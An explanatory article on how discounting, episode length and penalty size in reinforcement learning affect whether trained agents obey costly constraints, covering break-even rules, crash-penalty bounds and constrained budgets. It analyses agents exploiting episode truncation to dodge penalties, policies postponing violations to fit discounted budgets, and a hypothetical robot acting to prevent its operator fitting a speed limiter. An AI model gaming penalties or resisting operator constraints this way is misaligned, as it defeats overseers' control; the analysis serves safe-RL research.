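# Immediate reward and delayed penalties: how discounting affects whether learned policies comply with costly constraints

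## How a learning agent weighs a gain now against a penalty later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots, ride-hailing dispatch, hotel pricing and language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that after each action the agent is told its immediate reward, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

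That gap matters most when an action brings a reward now and a penalty later, as breaking a rule often does. A bus company that skips maintenance saves money this month and loses an engine next year. A trading program that exceeds its risk limit may profit for a while before it takes a loss, or may never take one. Whether a trained agent obeys such a rule depends partly on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 (written γ) that sets how much weight later rewards get in training. It also depends on how long each training run lasts and whether training ever connects the violation with the penalty.

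### Policy, return and value

Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for finishing its rounds quickly, but a rule forbids it to cut through a school playground. The shortcut saves time worth one unit of reward, but an inspector may later review the camera footage and fine the robot ten units.

The robot's *policy* is the procedure, usually a trained neural network, by which it chooses an action in each situation. An *episode* is one bounded run of training, for instance a single morning's deliveries in a simulator. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision, usually with less weight on the later ones:

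G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action and r₁ the reward one step later, so a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect on average from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A fine enters the sum as a negative reward, and no term represents the rule itself, although some methods track costs separately, with their own budget.

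Small changes in the weights can change which behaviour is best. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world that has three routes: a quick one with a modest payoff, a slower one that pays more, and a slightly slower one that pays slightly more still. An agent that counts only the next five steps gets 6 from the quick route and nothing from the others. If it counts all future steps with γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the middle one is best. At γ = 0.2, the quick route is best again.

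Rawat (2026) gives an example closer to rule-breaking in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. A manager runs a bus engine that is either fresh or worn. A fresh engine earns 1 per period and has an even chance of wearing out each time. A worn engine earns 0.2, and replacing it costs 0.5. Keeping a worn engine therefore earns 0.7 more than replacing it in the current period, so at γ = 0 the best policy never replaces an engine. At γ = 0.9, the value Rawat uses, the best policy replaces every worn engine. Replacement becomes the better choice at γ ≈ 0.61. Below that, the discounted future gain from having a fresh engine is less than 0.7.

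### What the discount factor stands for

Kaelbling and colleagues say the discount factor γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite.

Discounting makes it possible to compare rewards that continue forever. Without it, one unit of reward per step and two units per step both add up to infinity, so their totals can't be used to rank them. At γ = 0.99, the sums are 100 and 200. Rawat adds that discounting makes the standard procedure for computing values converge to a single answer. On this view, γ is a setting that an engineer tunes, and it doesn't describe anyone's preferences.

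On the survival reading, γ is the probability that the agent continues to the next step. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of being retired by its operator at every step, whatever it does. Its expected total reward, with no discounting, then equals its discounted reward at γ = 0.99. A later penalty weighs less because the robot may be retired before it arrives. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes this equivalence but notes that a constant γ may be a poor model when stopping depends on the agent's state or actions. This is a problem for studying violations, because being caught is one of the more common reasons for an agent to be switched off.

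Economists interpret γ as time preference, a person's willingness to trade later consumption for earlier. They try to estimate it from behaviour, whereas engineers choose its value. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 1% at γ = 0.99.

The arithmetic is the same on all three readings, so a developer can easily introduce a preference by accident. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 to make training settle faster also cuts the weight of a fine due in 500 steps from 61% of its face value to under 1%, even if nobody decided that late fines should matter less.

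γ can be summarized by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the span that holds all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. With ε at 5% and γ at 0.99, that span is 299 steps. Under either definition someone has to choose a time scale, but *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

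### The break-even rule

Suppose the robot gains b by taking the shortcut, and with probability p a fine of P follows n steps later. Nothing else about its future changes. The shortcut then adds b to the expected return and takes away p·γⁿ·P, so a policy that maximises return obeys the rule only if

b < p·γⁿ·P

Solving for the delay gives the range within which the fine deters:

n < ln(pP/b) / ln(1/γ)

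In the robot example, b = 1 and P = 10, so a fine that is certain deters violations as long as γⁿ stays above 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the weight γⁿ is 0.109 after 21 steps and 0.098 after 22, so the fine deters violations only if it arrives within 21 steps. If the inspector catches only half of all violations, γⁿ has to stay above 0.2.

| γ | Effective horizon | Longest delay that deters, p = 1 | Longest delay that deters, p = 0.5 |
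|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 160 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,301 | 1,608 |

The range is roughly 2.3 effective horizons when the fine is certain and 1.6 when its probability is 50%. The size of the fine matters little because the range grows only with its logarithm. Raising the fine from 10 to 100 at γ = 0.9 extends the range from 21 steps to 43, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends it about tenfold. If p falls below 0.1 in this example, the expected fine is smaller than the gain, so the agent does better by taking the shortcut even at γ = 1, when it does not discount the fine at all.

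This simplified rule assumes that the violation happens only once, that the agent is indifferent to risk, and that P is a fixed amount. The last assumption fails when the penalty is the loss of all later reward. The robot that loses its job, for example, loses a stream of rewards whose present value increases with γ.

The same weights apply to the reward the agent loses by obeying. Suppose the operator plans to fit a speed limiter in 100 steps' time, which would then reduce the robot's reward by 10 units, and the robot can act now to prevent it. Prevention is worth 0.0003 units at γ = 0.9, 3.7 at γ = 0.99 and 9.0 at γ = 0.999. So the values of γ that make a delayed fine effective also give the agent more reason to give up reward now to avoid a later constraint.

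### When the episode ends first

The reasoning so far assumes that the return extends until the fine arrives, but in training it often ends sooner. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) defines the return for an episode with a fixed last step T as a sum that stops at T. A fine due after T therefore has a weight of zero instead of the γⁿ given by the break-even rule, even if γ is raised to 0.999 or 1. In a 200-step episode, a robot that commits a violation at step 150 loses no return if the fine is due 60 steps later.

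Pardo and colleagues built a minimal case that they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward. It can also jump once into a trap, receiving a reward of 1 for the jump and a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best policy is to stay until the final step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. The agent can follow this policy only if it knows how much time remains. Without that information, its best policy is never to jump, so it appears better behaved. The researchers saw something similar in Hopper, a standard simulated robot that moves by hopping. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward at the end of the run, gaining a little distance from a fall that it would never have to recover from.

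Whether the end of an episode erases later penalties depends on how the training algorithm treats that end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for training environments, distinguishes *termination*, where the task is over, from *truncation*, where the experimenters only stopped the run. The algorithm assigns zero value to the future after termination, but after truncation it adds an estimate of what the last state would have been worth had the run continued. In the paper's example, a racing car crosses the finish line on course for a crash. The agent isn't penalized for the crash if the line terminates the episode, but if the line only truncates it, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued.

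That correction can work well. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, adding an estimate of future reward at each cut-off, and the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps. But the agent has to learn this estimate from experience. In Hopper, a fall follows a bad landing within a few steps, so even short episodes contain plenty of falls. If every delivery episode starts with a clean record and lasts 200 steps, and fines take 300 steps to arrive, no episode contains a fine and the agent can't learn to include fines in its estimate.

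### Steady and unsteady impatience

Weights of the form γⁿ give *exponential* discounting. An amount A after a delay D is worth A·γ^D, so each further step of delay removes the same fraction of its value. The main alternative in psychology is *hyperbolic* discounting, under which the same amount is worth A/(1+kD), where k measures impatience. Early steps of delay then remove a larger fraction of the value than later ones. Many experiments suggest that the choices of people and animals are closer to hyperbolic discounting than to exponential.

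Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* with a stranger who offers either $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many of the same people would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

The same reversal can make an agent break a rule it had planned to obey. Suppose a violation gains 1 and brings a fine of 3 that is certain to follow ten steps later, and let k = 0.5. Twenty steps before the opportunity, the gain is worth 1/(1+10) ≈ 0.09 and the fine 3/(1+15) ≈ 0.19, so the agent plans to comply. When the opportunity arrives, the gain is worth 1 and the fine 3/(1+5) = 0.5, so the agent breaks the rule. Its preference switches three steps before the opportunity, when the two values are equal. An exponential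 agent keeps to its plan because the comparison between 1 and 3γ¹⁰ is the same from any distance. It complies if γ is above about 0.896 and violates if γ is lower.

Cheung (2024) concludes in *Time Preference* that differences in exponential patience predict who makes far-sighted choices in general, but not who gives in to temptation. Economists usually model temptation with *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which is exponential except for an extra premium on the present, called present bias.

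Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, reproduced the contrast in software. Their agent had a perfect model of its environment and chose actions by planning ahead. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or start a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. With exponential discounting, it always followed its own plan. It took the 4 every time for γ up to 0.4, collecting 792 over 200 steps, and took the path every time for γ of 0.6 or more, collecting 33,000. At one hyperbolic setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start the path, but it never started and also finished with 792.

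Hyperbolic discounting can be a reasonable response to uncertainty about risk. Building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, Fedus and colleagues show that a known, constant risk of not surviving to collect a reward gives exponential weights, while uncertainty about the size of that risk can give hyperbolic ones. Surviving 365 days is evidence that the risk is low, so waiting one more day seems to add little risk. Most reinforcement learning uses a single fixed γ, which gives exponential weights, so γ is unlikely to explain why an agent trained that way appears to decide to obey and then lapses.

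### Four reasons for ignoring a late penalty

Suppose now that the finished robot keeps crossing the playground, although fines do follow. Watching it does not reveal why.

An agent that takes a gain of 1 now despite a fine of 10 later may be discounting the fine. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a fine due 50 steps after the gain reduces the return by only about 0.05. Alternatively, the agent's training episodes may have ended before the fine was due, in which case the fine did not reduce the return at any γ.

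A third possibility is that the agent never encountered a fine in training. A reinforcement learner has to gather its own experience of what actions lead to, while an agent that learns from a fixed log of past data depends on what Rawat calls coverage, meaning whether the log contains the actions in question. Rare penalties are easy to miss. If one violation in a thousand brings a fine of 5,000, the average fine per violation is 5 and obedience is clearly the better policy. Yet an agent that commits a thousand violations in training has a 37% chance of never encountering the fine, in which case it learns to treat the shortcut as carrying no penalty.

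Lastly, the fine may have arrived within the episode, barely discounted, without training linking it to the shortcut. This is a failure of *credit assignment*, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes as the problem of learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The robot has made hundreds of other decisions by the time the fine arrives, and if its inputs hold no record of the shortcut, the fine seems to occur at random, whether or not the robot took the shortcut.

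Discounting and short episodes are part of the objective, so even a perfect optimiser would cross the playground, and better training makes the violation more reliable. Never having been fined, or failing to trace a fine back to the action that caused it, is a fault in the learning, and a perfect optimiser would obey. The two kinds of problem need different remedies. Raising γ won't help a robot that has never been fined, and if a fine takes 300 steps to arrive, the robot won't learn about it from a million more 200-step episodes.

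### The γ of training and the patience of the policy

The discount factor γ is part of the training objective. Rawat separates training, in which an algorithm updates the agent's parameters, from execution, in which the frozen policy only acts. A frozen policy maps situations to actions without using γ, unless it plans afresh at each step, as the agent in Lamont and colleagues' experiment does. An agent's *patience*, meaning the weight its choices give to later outcomes, should therefore be measured from those choices rather than inferred from a training value such as γ = 0.999.

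The discount factor γ used in training may not match how farsighted the trained agent's behavior is. A robot trained at γ = 0.999 that never encountered a fine will not have learned to give up a gain now to avoid a fine later. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method with γ = 0, an effective horizon of one step, in which the reward for each action includes an overseer's approval of its likely long-run effects. The trained agent can then act as if it looked ahead, although the foresight comes from the overseer. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) observes that the best policy at γ = 0 is still optimal for that γ, and is "myopic" only in comparison with what a γ close enough to 1 would recommend.

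The break-even rule suggests a way to measure a policy's patience, which is to vary the delay of a guaranteed fine of 10 against an immediate gain of 1 and record the delay at which the policy stops complying. If it stops at about 50 steps, it behaves as if γ were 0.955. One such test can't be used to distinguish impatience from a belief that fines are rare, since either would shorten the delay. Repeating the test with a fine of 100 separates the two. For an exponential discounter, the break-even delay grows by ln(10)/ln(1/γ) steps, which is 50 if γ is 0.955, and the probability of the fine cancels out of this difference.

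## How large a penalty must be to prevent a crash several steps away

The break-even rule covers one violation and one penalty after a fixed delay. The penalty needed to prevent a crash is harder to calculate, because the agent keeps acting, and may keep earning reward, between the mistake and the impact. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the pedestrian in two seconds even if it brakes at once. A penalty for the collision only helps if it changes an earlier decision, made while the car could still stop.

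*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts with a similar car example and derives a penalty large enough to make an agent brake in time.

### Irrecoverable states

The engineer first lists the states that count as violations, such as a car touching a pedestrian. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not a violation itself but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Thomas and colleagues call a state *unsafe* if it is a violation or irrecoverable, and *safe* otherwise. A safe state therefore always offers at least one action that leads to another safe state, so an agent that starts safe can stay safe forever.

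For the derivation, the engineer needs to know only a horizon, H*, within which every irrecoverable state must end in a violation. Identifying the irrecoverable states themselves would take detailed knowledge of how the car moves, and the engineer doesn't have to do it. If the car's top speed is 20 metres per second, H* is the four seconds it needs to stop, or 40 steps for a controller that acts ten times a second. The result doesn't apply to tasks where the agent can postpone an inevitable failure indefinitely, because they have no such horizon.

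### The bound and its proof

Before any violation, the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. After a violation, the agent receives −C at every later step, whatever it does. The proof compares the highest return possible after an unsafe action with the lowest return the agent could get after a safe action if it continues to avoid violations.

An unsafe action leads to a violation within H* steps. At best, the agent earns r_max on each of those steps and then pays C forever, which gives a return of

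[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward at every step, its return is

r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is better whenever the second amount exceeds the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ turns this condition into

r_max − γ^H*·(r_max + C) < r_min

and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

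Any C above this value makes every safe action better than every unsafe one, so the policy with the highest return never enters an irrecoverable state. Strictly, the exponent should be H* + 1, because H* counts steps from the irrecoverable state, which comes one step after the unsafe action. For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, this raises the bound from 0.106 to 0.117. A smaller C may be enough, since few tasks give the maximum reward for every dangerous step and the minimum for every safe one.

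The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result. When outcomes are random, a large penalty also lowers the value of the safe action, because that action can still end in a crash. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a safe action carries a risk below p, while an unsafe one leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty works only if q·γ^H is larger than p, but they also note that q can't exceed p. Since γ^H is less than 1, the two conditions can't both hold, so the sketch doesn't solve the problem.

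### Why late consequences need enormous penalties

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/γ^H* − 1:

| γ | H* = 10 | H* = 100 | H* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 37,600 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 151 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The term 1/γ^H* doubles with every 69 steps of delay at γ = 0.99, and with every 7 steps at γ = 0.9. The number of steps can grow even if the task doesn't change. If the car's controller acts a hundred times a second instead of ten, the same four seconds contain 400 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the bound rises from 0.49 to 55.

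The penalty is workable when the crash follows within seconds, but not for a rule such as engine maintenance, where neglect may cause damage thousands of steps later. With a delay of 5,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty C would have to be about 7 × 10²¹. A developer then has to raise γ or penalise the agent sooner.

Raising γ greatly reduces the penalty needed to prevent a distant crash. A penalty of C at every step from the crash onward is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1−γ) at the moment of the crash. For a crash 500 steps away, that single penalty must exceed about 15,100 at γ = 0.99 but only 649 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls towards 500, the most reward the agent could collect before the crash.

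More patience doesn't always reduce the penalty needed, though. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies a single penalty paid on failure. It proves that a finite penalty is always enough if failure, once unavoidable, must happen within a bounded time, and that any larger penalty also works in theory. Its example is a robot at the edge of a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without losing more. If it drives off the edge instead, it gains 1 unit per second while it falls, and then it breaks.

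Suppose the robot needs five seconds to cross the shelf and one second to fall. The paper's formula then gives a minimum penalty of 59 if γ is 0.007 per second, because a penalty one second away is discounted to almost nothing. The minimum drops to 4.2 at γ = 0.51 and rises again to 5.9 at γ = 0.99, where the penalty counts almost in full but so does the negative reward from all five seconds of the crossing. With no discounting, crossing safely loses 5 units of reward and falling gains 1, so the penalty has to exceed 6. As with the delivery robot and its speed limiter, a higher γ also strengthens the incentive to escape a constraint.

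The alternative is to apply the penalty earlier. Massiani, Heim and colleagues advise penalising the first doomed state when one leads to another. The penalty is then discounted over fewer steps, but someone has to recognise that the state is doomed.

The minimum penalty also depends on the ordinary reward. In a satellite simulation with γ = 0.6, a token penalty for crashing or drifting out of radio range is enough when the satellite is rewarded only at the target point. Rewarding it for being near the right altitude at any speed raises the minimum to 111, because a satellite that is already certain to crash can still collect the reward. Deducting reward for high speed and thruster use raises the minimum to 136, because safe satellites also incur those deductions.

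### Tests on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into an algorithm called SMBPO, for safe model-based policy optimization. It trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state, then simulates short sequences of actions from states the robot has already visited. If a simulated sequence reaches a violation, the algorithm gives that state a value of −C/(1−γ), so the policy can learn from simulated violations as well as real ones. The algorithm recomputes C from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far.

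The experiments used four standard simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" that must keep its head off the ground, the four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward, and a violation ended the episode. All experiments used γ = 0.99, simulated sequences of 10 steps and five random seeds. The comparison included MBPO, the same algorithm with C = 0, and four methods that learn without a predictive model and estimate the risk of violation separately from the reward.

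Thomas and colleagues plot return against total violations during training but give no table of counts. SMBPO matched or beat the returns of the four model-free methods "with a fraction of the violations". MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations, and since the two differ only in C, the penalty explains the difference. When C was set by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower gains in reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) compared SMBPO with two of the same methods on the same four robots and also found that SMBPO had much higher returns with few violations. The paper's own method, which needs no predictive model, did slightly worse than SMBPO on Ant and the cheetah but better on Hopper and the Humanoid.

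These experiments cover the easy cases in the table. At γ = 0.99, a fall ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight, so discounting has little effect on the result. The rival methods were also handicapped by a separate discount factor for their risk estimates, which the researchers tuned among 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and set to 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, a fall that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as a risk of only 0.6%. Part of SMBPO's advantage may therefore come from giving distant falls more weight.

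*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the same bound with H* = 10 but also penalizes the agent for risk before a crash. Its method learns to estimate the risk of failure and reduces any positive reward in proportion to it, so a fast but unstable stride earns less reward while the robot is still upright. Across seven simulated tasks, the paper reports considerably fewer violations than six other methods, including one that used the crash penalty alone, with similar or higher returns. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the bound to agents that learn from a fixed log of data, using H* to calculate how low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be.

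### When the end of an episode is itself a penalty

In the SMBPO experiments, Thomas and colleagues removed the *alive bonus* from the rewards for Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. This bonus, a standard part of those rewards, is a constant amount the robot receives at every step until it falls. Because a fall ends the episode, the bonus rewards staying upright even without a penalty for falling. On Ant the bonus is 1 per step, so at γ = 0.99 losing it forever reduces the discounted return by 100.

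The bonus and the penalty C are interchangeable, because adding b to a robot's reward at every step until it falls ranks its policies in the same order as subtracting b at every step after the fall instead. The table above therefore also gives the bonus needed to prevent a fall. At γ = 0.99, Ant's bonus of 1 is more than enough for a fall ten steps away, but too small for one a hundred steps away, where the bound is 1.7.

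If ordinary steps give negative rewards, ending the episode spares the agent from receiving more of them. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this effect in a three-state environment. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. In one version every step gives a reward of +1, so the agent should keep going, and in the other every step gives −1, so it should end the episode at once. Putting these rewards into the bound gives C > −1 for the first version, so no penalty is needed to keep the agent going, and C > 1 for the second. A higher γ increases the benefit of ending the episode because the negative rewards the agent avoids are discounted less.

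A robot penalized for using energy at every step can learn to fall over. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found such a solution while mapping the ways to balance a simulated pendulum, and argued that earlier work had not emphasized this danger enough. The paper lists two remedies, an alive bonus and a penalty on the final step.

The bonus can also be too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and excluded the bonus when scoring the trained policies. The walker did best with a bonus of 1. Without a bonus it had trouble finding a basic gait, and at 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, saw an extreme case in Hopper. They penalized unhealthy states by 500 and rewarded the robot for varying its actions. When they increased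 the reward for variety, the trained robot sometimes stood still and collected its bonus.

Researchers still use survival rewards. *HuMBLE* (2026), on training robots to walk from human motion, includes a constant one to discourage early termination. The notes to *SafeExplorer* (2026) show that the details differ between benchmarks. On the step when the robot fails, the half-cheetah environment gives a penalty of 1, the robot dog Go1 receives zero, and Ant still receives its bonus of 1, minus small penalties for effort and contact. Incentives can therefore differ even between robots that receive no explicit penalty for falling.

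### Penalties that are too large

Any penalty above the bound works for an agent that knows the exact value of every action, but a learning agent has to estimate those values, and a very large penalty magnifies errors in those estimates. At γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 have a discounted sum of at most 100. With a crash penalty of 15,100, an error of one percentage point in the estimated chance of a crash changes an action's estimated value by 151, which is more than the maximum total reward. The agent may then avoid useful actions because they resemble actions that once led to a crash.

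Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that is still enough. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible. Their "Minmax" penalty is

(r_max − r_min)·D/K

The *diameter*, D, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to reach an ending. The *controllability*, K, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if actions have deterministic results and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. Without discounting, the required penalty grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially.

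In the four-state example, every move gives a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two moves away. Without an added penalty for the unsafe state, the agent goes there because it loses less reward on the way. With r_max = 0, r_min = −1, D = 2 and K = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2, and any larger penalty makes the agent go to the goal instead.

The formula is best read as the smallest penalty that works for every reward function within the given range. A particular reward function may need less, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far when they also claim that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe, whatever the rewards. For example, if the reward for reaching the goal were 10, the formula would give a penalty of 22, yet the agent would go to the goal without any penalty.

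D and K are hard to measure, so their algorithm estimates the penalty during training. It tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has assigned to any state, and applies the difference as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. They first tested this in a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the agent kept falling into the lava when the penalty was small, and training took longer when it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. With more frequent random moves, the learned penalty rose, but so did the failure rate, because the agent started next to the lava.

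In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard training algorithm kept colliding, and so did two methods meant to eliminate collisions. With the learned penalty, the standard algorithm had far fewer failures and somewhat lower returns. This is good evidence that −1 was too small, but weaker evidence for learning the penalty, because the main comparison didn't include a larger fixed penalty. The method applies only to violations that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad.

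Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat the size of the penalty as a matter of trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that a penalty that is too large makes training unstable, while one that is too small fails to enforce the constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard corrects dangerous actions, and the agent receives a penalty when it needs correcting. Only high penalties reduced the corrections for a simulated quadrotor, while a low penalty worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its method with agents that received a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 per violation. Its quadrotor agents started from a policy that could already fly, to avoid poor exploration early in training.

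Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues show that no finite penalty reduces the probability of unsafe actions to zero in soft actor-critic, the algorithm on which both SMBPO and the method of Honari and colleagues build. Soft actor-critic rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, so the best policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. A large enough penalty does make the most likely action safe in every state from which the agent can still avoid failure, so a developer can train the agent with randomness and then have it always take the most likely action. The required penalty increases with the reward for randomness and still grows exponentially with the longest possible delay before a failure.

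A fixed penalty also works poorly when the designer will accept some risk. In an example from Massiani, Heim and colleagues, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous but rewarding action 10% of the time. The agent does best by always taking the action if the penalty is below 10, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency gives the same return, so the agent has no incentive to choose 10% over any other frequency.

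## Safety budgets that discount later violations

A fixed penalty tends to make an agent break a rule either always or never. A designer who wants to allow a limited number of violations can instead count them separately from the reward and cap the count. The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a second total, the cost, within a budget.

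The cost total has its own discount factor, so a violation late in an episode can use up far less of the budget than an early one.

### The budget and the multiplier

At each step t of a CMDP, the agent receives a reward r_t and incurs a cost c_t, which is often just 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write the problem as

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γ_c·c₁ + γ_c²·c₂ + …] ≤ d

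Here d is the cost budget, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and E is an average over chance events and starting states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this constraint among the most popular ways to express safety. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO), two well-known algorithms, build on it.

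RCPO is a *Lagrangian* method, which means that it turns the constraint into a price. Such methods subtract λ·(C − d) from the return, where C is the policy's discounted cost and λ, the *multiplier*, is a number that the algorithm adjusts after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

With a small step size η, λ rises gradually while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) explains why this leads to the right policy. For any fixed policy, the worst λ is zero if the policy stays within the budget and infinite if it doesn't. The policy that does best against the worst λ is therefore the best one within the budget.

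Wachi and colleagues note that reward and cost merge into a single return when the reward discount factor γ equals the cost discount factor γ_c. The agent then trains on r_t − λc_t, so each violation carries an ordinary penalty of λ when it happens. Training adjusts λ to meet the budget the designer chose.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut worth 1 at every step, with both discount factors at 0.99 and a budget of 10. Taking every shortcut has a discounted cost of 100. With η = 0.01, λ rises from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1.8, and the robot stops taking shortcuts. λ then falls by 0.1 per round. After nine rounds it is back at 0.9, and the robot takes every shortcut for one round before the cycle repeats. The average cost over the ten rounds is 10, but each policy in the cycle has a cost of either 100 or 0. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, so the swings are smaller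 but still occur.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) is designed to shorten this lag between a violation and the multiplier's response. It adds a second term to λ that applies only while the policy is over budget. This term is the excess cost divided by the square of the cost's slope, times a constant between 0 and 1. The slope measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. The correction is stronger when the slope is shallow, because the policy then has to change more to get back within budget, and gentler when the slope is steep, to avoid overshooting.

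They compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. On PointButton, a navigation task, CSPO had a return of 10.15 at a cost of 24.4, while the plain Lagrangian version of the same underlying algorithm had a return of 9.05 at a cost of 24.1. On Hopper, CSPO had a return of 1,692 and the Lagrangian version had 607, both within the limit. The paper overstates the results when it says that CSPO consistently has the best returns on the locomotion tasks. On the half-cheetah, CSPO had a return of 2,008, and at least four other methods had higher returns within the limit, the highest being 2,871.

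CSPO speeds up the correction from one round of training to the next, but it doesn't change how the budget weighs violations within an episode. Its formal definition discounts costs at the same rate as rewards.

### From a rate of violations to a discounted budget

A limit on safety usually starts as a rate or a count. Ma and colleagues wanted their simulated robots to take a dangerous action on at most 10% of steps. To turn this into a discounted budget, they assume that violations are spread evenly over the episode, so that each step adds 0.1 to the cost on average. Over N steps the discounted total is

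d = 0.1·(1 − γ_c^N)/(1 − γ_c)

For episodes of 1,000 steps and γ_c = 0.99, this gives a budget of 10.

The conversion works only if the violations really are spread evenly. A policy that commits none for the first 230 steps and one at every step afterwards has a discounted cost of about 9.9, so it passes:

| Pattern over 1,000 steps | Violations | Discounted cost | Within a budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
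| A 10% chance at every step | 100 on average | 10.0 | Yes |
| Every one of the first 11 steps, then none | 11 | 10.5 | No |
| None for 230 steps, then every step | 770 | 9.9 | Yes |

The designer intended to allow about 100 violations, but a policy with 770 meets the budget and one with 11 exceeds it. If the task never ended, the third policy could keep violating the constraint at every step and its discounted cost would still be only 9.9.

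### When it pays to postpone violations

The budget allows the agent to postpone violations, but postponing them does not always increase its discounted reward. If a violation is worth 1 whenever it happens and γ equals γ_c, delay reduces the violation's value to the agent and its weight in the budget at the same rate. The agent therefore gains about 10 in discounted reward whether it spreads its violations out or saves them for the end.

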